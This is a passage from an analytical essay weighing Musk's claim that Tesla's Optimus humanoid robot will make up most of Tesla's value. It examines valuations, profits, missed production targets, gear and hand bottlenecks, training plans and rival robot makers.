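On these forecasts, Optimus cannot plausibly be 80 percent of what Tesla is worth today, and it would be even harder for it to become 80 percent of a much more valuable company. The forecasts could easily be too low. Almost nobody has bought a humanoid robot for ordinary work yet, so the banks have little to extrapolate from, and a robot that could do most physical jobs would have a market far larger than $200 billion. Musk's claim depends on the forecasts being far too low or on Tesla taking most of the sales.

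### Whether investors have already paid for success

When Percoco downgraded Tesla in December 2025, he wrote that the "catalysts for its non-auto businesses appear priced at current levels", meaning that good news about robots and robotaxis might not lift the shares much because buyers already expected it. Days earlier Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, had called Tesla "ridiculously overvalued". The shares then cost 210 times projected earnings, the second-highest ratio in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to EVXL's *Morgan Stanley Downgrades Tesla Stock, Cites ‘Full Valuation’* (2025).

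Eisman, another investor who bet against housing, made a similar point on his podcast in September 2026. Tiarsmith (2026) reported in *Eisman* that Tesla was trading at 220 times expected 2026 earnings and General Motors at 6.5 times. At GM's ratio, Tesla's expected earnings of $1.73 a share would give a share price of about $11. Eisman thought the only explanation was that some investors believe Tesla's robotaxi business "will conquer the world", and he called himself a sceptic.

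Eisman's argument is about robotaxis, and citing it against Optimus stretches it. It does fit Percoco's breakdown, where robotaxis and network services make up $270 of the $410 a share. If both were worthless, Tesla would be worth $140 a share, and Optimus's part would rise from 13 to 39 percent even though its dollar value stayed the same. Eisman gives a reason to doubt Tesla's share price, but if he is right, Optimus's percentage of Tesla's value would move closer to Musk's figure.

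The bulls reply that this year's profit is a poor guide to a company that is spending heavily on products it has barely begun to sell. Sirois (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Be Seen as an AI Company*, recommends selling the shares but concedes that today's ratio could look reasonable in hindsight if Optimus and Cybercab get even partway to management's targets. Percoco's December 2025 estimates ranged from $145 a share in his pessimistic case to $860 in his optimistic one.

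I don't think a high ratio settles much about the robot.

 Someone could accept Musk's long-run forecast and still lose money by paying too much for the shares today.

### Weak car sales and profit

Some investors thought Musk was changing the subject when he posted the 80 percent figure. Bloomberg's *Tesla Talks Robots as Skeptics See Soft Sales, Inflated Stock* (2025) contrasted the post with stagnating sales and an expected fall of nearly 30 percent in Tesla's 2025 earnings. According to Axios, Fred Lambert, editor-in-chief of the electric-vehicle site Electrek, called Tesla's master plan "a smorgasbord of AI promises" about a robot that "can't even serve popcorn".

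The sales part of this objection is weaker than it was. Revenue rose 25.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and was roughly flat in the third, when Tesla delivered 486,500 vehicles, 2 percent fewer than a year earlier. But profit is still poor. Operating profit (profit before interest and tax) fell 56 percent in the third quarter to $718 million, according to one report.

Bulls can fairly answer that Tesla chose to spend the money. Research and development spending rose 69 percent in that quarter to $2.76 billion. That increase of about $1.1 billion more than accounts for the fall of about $0.9 billion in operating profit. Morgan Stanley expects Tesla to spend $2.9 billion more than it brings in during 2026 and $9.7 billion more in 2027, as 金融界 reported. Tesla can afford that, since it held $43.5 billion in cash at mid-year, according to Sirois. But a chip factory it plans with SpaceX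 could eventually cost more than $100 billion, which would be much harder to pay for out of car profits.

### Musk's record with robotaxis

Eisman also noted that Tesla's shares fell 6 percent on the day of its robotaxi event, and pointed to Musk's "history of overpromising and under delivering". In April 2019, for example, Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In September 2025 its robotaxis in Austin still carried a human operator.

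Tesla's robotaxis have since made progress. Tiarsmith wrote that by September 2026 Tesla was offering unsupervised rides in six cities. Morgan Stanley estimated that the robotaxis' weekly driverless mileage grew from about 44,000 in early July to 558,000 in October, by which time the Cybercab fleet in Austin had passed 300. Bulls can say that Musk was late but right about the direction, though the fleet is still far short of a million cars.

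At a 10 percent annual discount rate, a six-year delay reduces the present value of a business by 44 percent. That is a large loss, but it would not by itself ruin an investment in something as big as Musk describes. The robotaxi record is evidence against his dates, but so far it shows very little about the eventual size of the business.

### Rivals

A delay also gives competitors time. Morgan Stanley lists pressure from established carmakers, Chinese competitors and large technology companies among the risks to its valuation, 金融界 reported. By the earlier arithmetic for 2050, Tesla needs 53 percent of world sales at a 20 percent margin to meet the 80 percent claim. If a price war halved that margin, the required share would exceed 100 percent.

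Bulls answer, much as Musk did in 2024, that rivals will struggle to match Tesla's experience in manufacturing and AI. 易 accepts these advantages but considers it unproven how far they apply to humanoids. Robotaxis may provide an early test. ARK expects Tesla to overtake Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver years before Tesla did. If Tesla overtakes it, investors will have more reason to believe that Tesla can also win most of a market for robots.

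## What Tesla has built so far

Musk's near-term promises for Optimus have deadlines, so anyone can compare them with what Tesla has since achieved. Tesla has variously promised to build robots, to put them to work in its own factories and to sell them to others. It could keep the first promise by building robots that do nothing useful. Tesla publishes how many cars it builds and delivers every quarter but has not done the same for Optimus, so figures for how many robots it has built come mostly from press reports based on unnamed insiders and suppliers.

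### Targets and outcomes

In June 2024, at the shareholder meeting that Juurikas (2024) covered in *Overview of the Tesla Shareholder Meeting 2024*, Musk predicted that Tesla would have over 1,000 robots working in its factories in 2025. Tesla later aimed to build 5,000 that year. Fortune reported that it had built only hundreds of prototypes by September 2025. China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets in the robot's motors, and the head of the programme had left in June. Tesla stopped buying parts the same month to redesign core systems. The prototypes in its battery workshops were reportedly less than half as efficient as people.

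According to Longport's coverage of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, the third version of Optimus, the first meant for mass production, was due in early 2026, and Tesla planned to start the production line before the end of that year. Tesla repeated the early 2026 date in January, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). By April it had moved the debut to the middle of the year, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

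| Date of target | What Tesla or Musk promised | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Start of production | End of 2023 | Missed by more than two years |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 robots working in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Not disclosed; almost certainly missed |
| Early 2025 | 5,000 robots built | 2025 | Not disclosed; hundreds by September |
| October 2025 | Third version shown | First quarter of 2026 | Missed; moved to mid-2026 |
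| October 2025 | Fremont line started | End of 2026 | Met |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public | 2027 | Not yet due |
| April 2026 | First deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Moved to around the end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | A "very useful" robot, made at scale | About the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

In April, Tesla said it would start the line in late July or August, and it roughly met that schedule. The news site The Information reported that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in August, up from a few dozen a week in the second quarter (summarised in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*).

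The delay that matters most for Musk's revenue forecast is in deliveries of Optimus to outside customers, which Tesla pushed back by a year or more between the April and October earnings calls.

### Production at Fremont and in Texas

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that Optimus production had begun at Fremont, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It listed the line's status as "Early Ramp" and left the capacity column blank. 易 reported that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or separate revenue for Optimus. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) adds that Tesla considers its current manufacturing setup good enough for a commercial product, although the design and methods may still change. The current robot is apparently not ready for sale. According to The Information, Tesla plans to sell a later version that has to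 pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

On the earnings call that day, Musk said that deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. This is compatible with his December forecast of a useful robot made at scale in the fourth quarter, since Tesla could make many robots and keep most of them.

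The widely quoted figure of a million robots a year at Fremont is the line's designed capacity, which is what it could make with every machine running and every part on hand. Tesla warns in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that installed capacity is not the current production rate, which also depends on equipment uptime and the supply of components.

Tesla's car plants can produce far less than their capacity. They can build at least 2.125 million Model 3s and Model Ys a year, and in the second quarter of 2026 they ran at about 83 percent of that rate. The Cybertruck line can build more than 125,000 trucks a year. Tesla built 8,822 vehicles other than Model 3s and Model Ys that quarter. Even if all of them were Cybertrucks, the line ran at only about 28 percent of capacity.

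A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week, which Musk said was at least a year away. If "several hundred" a week means 500, Fremont is running at 2.5 percent of that rate. Managers were reportedly aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, which would be about 5 percent.

The Texas factory is for a later model, Optimus 4, according to *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), statementdog's transcript of the July earnings call. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives 10 million robots a year as the factory's long-term design capacity. The building will cover more than 7 million square feet. *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (宋, 2026) reported that its main structure was about 65 percent assembled on 18 November, with initial production planned for the end of 2026 and volume production for summer 2027. That schedule looks tight, because part of the frame was still missing six weeks before the end of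 the year.

### Hands and gears

Musk and his engineers have been fairly open about why Optimus isn't ready. They regard the hand as the hardest part of the hardware. It needs fingers soft enough to pick up delicate objects and sensors that survive constant use. Musk also said the robot as a whole must not wear out after a month. A hand that closes once every ten seconds, day and night, closes more than 3 million times a year. In 2025 Tesla was reportedly storing nearly complete robot bodies that lacked hands and forearms, and The Information still described the hands as fragile a year later.

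Tesla has put the motors that move Optimus's fingers in the forearm, which saves space in the palm, and connected them to the fingers with parts modelled on human tendons. The hand it showed in 2024 could move in 22 independent ways, twice as many as the previous one. This allows finer movements, but more moving parts can also mean more repairs.

A Tesla engineer also mentioned the reliability of the robot's custom gears on the October call. Many robot joints use a harmonic reducer, which turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into slow, strong movement. An oval plug spins inside a thin, flexible metal cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring. The cup usually has two teeth fewer than the ring, so each full turn of the motor moves the joint by only two teeth. The cup bends with every turn, so it needs very good metal and precisely cut teeth to last.

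A million robots would need 14 million of these gears, about six times current world output according to figures 肖 reports, so the world makes roughly 2.3 million a year. If Tesla bought them all, it could build about 167,000 robots a year, a sixth of Fremont's designed capacity. Even building 1,000 robots a week would take almost a third of the world's supply.

Tesla plans to make the gears itself. According to 史, Musk told shareholders in December that some of Tesla's gear-cutting methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones while holding tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre. If he meant output per machine, Tesla could supply a million robots with about 60 percent as many machines as the whole industry runs today. That is a large but feasible investment, so the gear shortage looks more likely to delay production than to limit it permanently.

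Other parts can delay production too. Musk said that about 10,000 things have to go right to produce the robot and that production will move only as fast as the slowest. If each of 10,000 parts independently had a 99.99 percent chance of being available on a given day, the factory would have everything it needs on only 37 percent of days. Stocks of spare parts help, but not while engineers are still changing the design.

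### Training a robot without a fleet

Optimus's software may take longer to fix than its hardware. According to The Information, the robots in Tesla's factories work in closely supervised areas, and Tesla programs them for specific tasks. The trillions of dollars in value that Musk predicts depend on a robot that can learn almost any physical job. He said in October that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's basic design.

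Tesla collects driving data from millions of owners' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. The robots first learn from recordings of people. 易 writes that Tesla uses footage of its factory staff, demonstrations by data-collection teams and videos from the internet. The robots then have to practise. Musk wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them for an "Optimus Academy", where they would try a wide range of tasks so that Tesla could use the results to improve the AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). The training method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that score well. Some of the practice will take place in simulation.

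At 500 robots a week, building the Academy's fleet would take 20 to 40 weeks. Ten thousand robots practising 20 hours a day would collect about 23 years of experience every day. Few rivals could afford to build that many robots before selling any, so the fleet would give Tesla an advantage if the method works.

Stanciuc calls the practice "self-play", a term best known from AI systems that mastered board games by playing against themselves. A game has a clear winner, which gives the software a reliable score, but folding a shirt or fitting a cable doesn't, so Tesla needs another way to judge each attempt. Physical robots can also break things when they fail. More practice should still help, but it is much less certain that skills learned on the Academy's tasks will carry over to jobs the robots have never tried, which is the ability customers would be paying for.

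### The promised demonstration

Musk promised in October that Tesla would release a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed it to do. In a November interview he said the video would come within another two months and would be authentic, with no remote operator and no fixed routine. 宋 writes that human operators had helped with parts of earlier Optimus videos, and people in the industry said the same of the robots that mingled with guests at a Tesla event in 2024.

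The video had apparently not appeared by 8 December. At the start of the month, Tesla and SpaceX had instead shown Groktimus, an AI that plays computer games live. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes it as combining Tesla's vision technology with SpaceX's Grok model. The companies presented it as relevant to controlling Optimus, but playing a game doesn't require a hand with a sense of touch.

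On 5 December Tesla's British branch posted a film of Optimus's hand fitting parts into a watch, adding a card to a house of cards and picking up a raspberry. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, presumes it is a concept film promoting an exhibition in London. The film is therefore poor evidence of what the hand can do. The October promise set a deadline of about 21 December and the November promise set one in January, so the real demonstration is not yet late.

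### Whether the robot should look human

Some roboticists think Tesla has made the problem harder than necessary. RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-car maker Rivian and chairs the factory-robot company Mind Robotics, told CNN, in a 6 December report carried by KSL, that nothing about the human body evolved for factory work. Each additional way a robot can move adds the cost of a motor, gearbox and electronics, so his company's robots have no legs. He also considers a spine unnecessary. Another robotics chief executive, whom CNN did not name, said that wheels are better on flat floors and that the right number of fingers is an open question.

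Defenders of the human shape reply that people have built the world around their own bodies. A robot with legs and hands can climb stairs, open doors and use ordinary tools, so its owner doesn't have to rebuild the workplace. One design can also do many jobs, which lets a manufacturer make it in far larger numbers and at lower cost than a specialised machine. The shape probably helps with training too, since a robot built like a person can more easily copy people's movements from video.

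Scaringe sells a competing product, but his argument is strongest for the industrial jobs where Tesla plans to start. Factory floors are flat, and a company that needs one task done thousands of times a day can pay for a machine that does only that. A robot with fewer joints also needs fewer of the scarce gears. The case for legs is better in homes, which have stairs and many kinds of small jobs. But Musk expects businesses to use three to five robots for every personal one. If cheaper wheeled machines take much of the factory work, Optimus loses a large part of the market his forecasts depend on.

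### Rivals

Musk says no competitor is close to Tesla. Lambert considers the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics at least as far along, though he notes that they face the same problems with hands, durability and AI. Boston Dynamics said in January 2026 that it had already committed all of that year's Atlas humanoids to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai is its parent company and DeepMind is a research partner, so Atlas too is still some way from being sold on an open market.

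The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. That total includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000, or about 230 a week, were full-size humanoids with AI that lets them act in the physical world, the category closest to Optimus. Tesla's reported output of several hundred a week in August exceeded that rate, so it may have caught up with the rest of the full-size market in manufacturing within months of starting. But its rivals sold their 6,000 robots, while Tesla kept most of its own for testing and training.

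The worldwide market for humanoid robots is still tiny compared with what Musk expects. EconoTimes reported in October that he foresees 100 million of them by 2031. If 2026 sales are about 72,000, twice the first-half figure, annual sales would have to quadruple every year for the next five years to reach that total. They would pass 18 million in 2030, when the research firm TrendForce expects sales of a little over 2 million.
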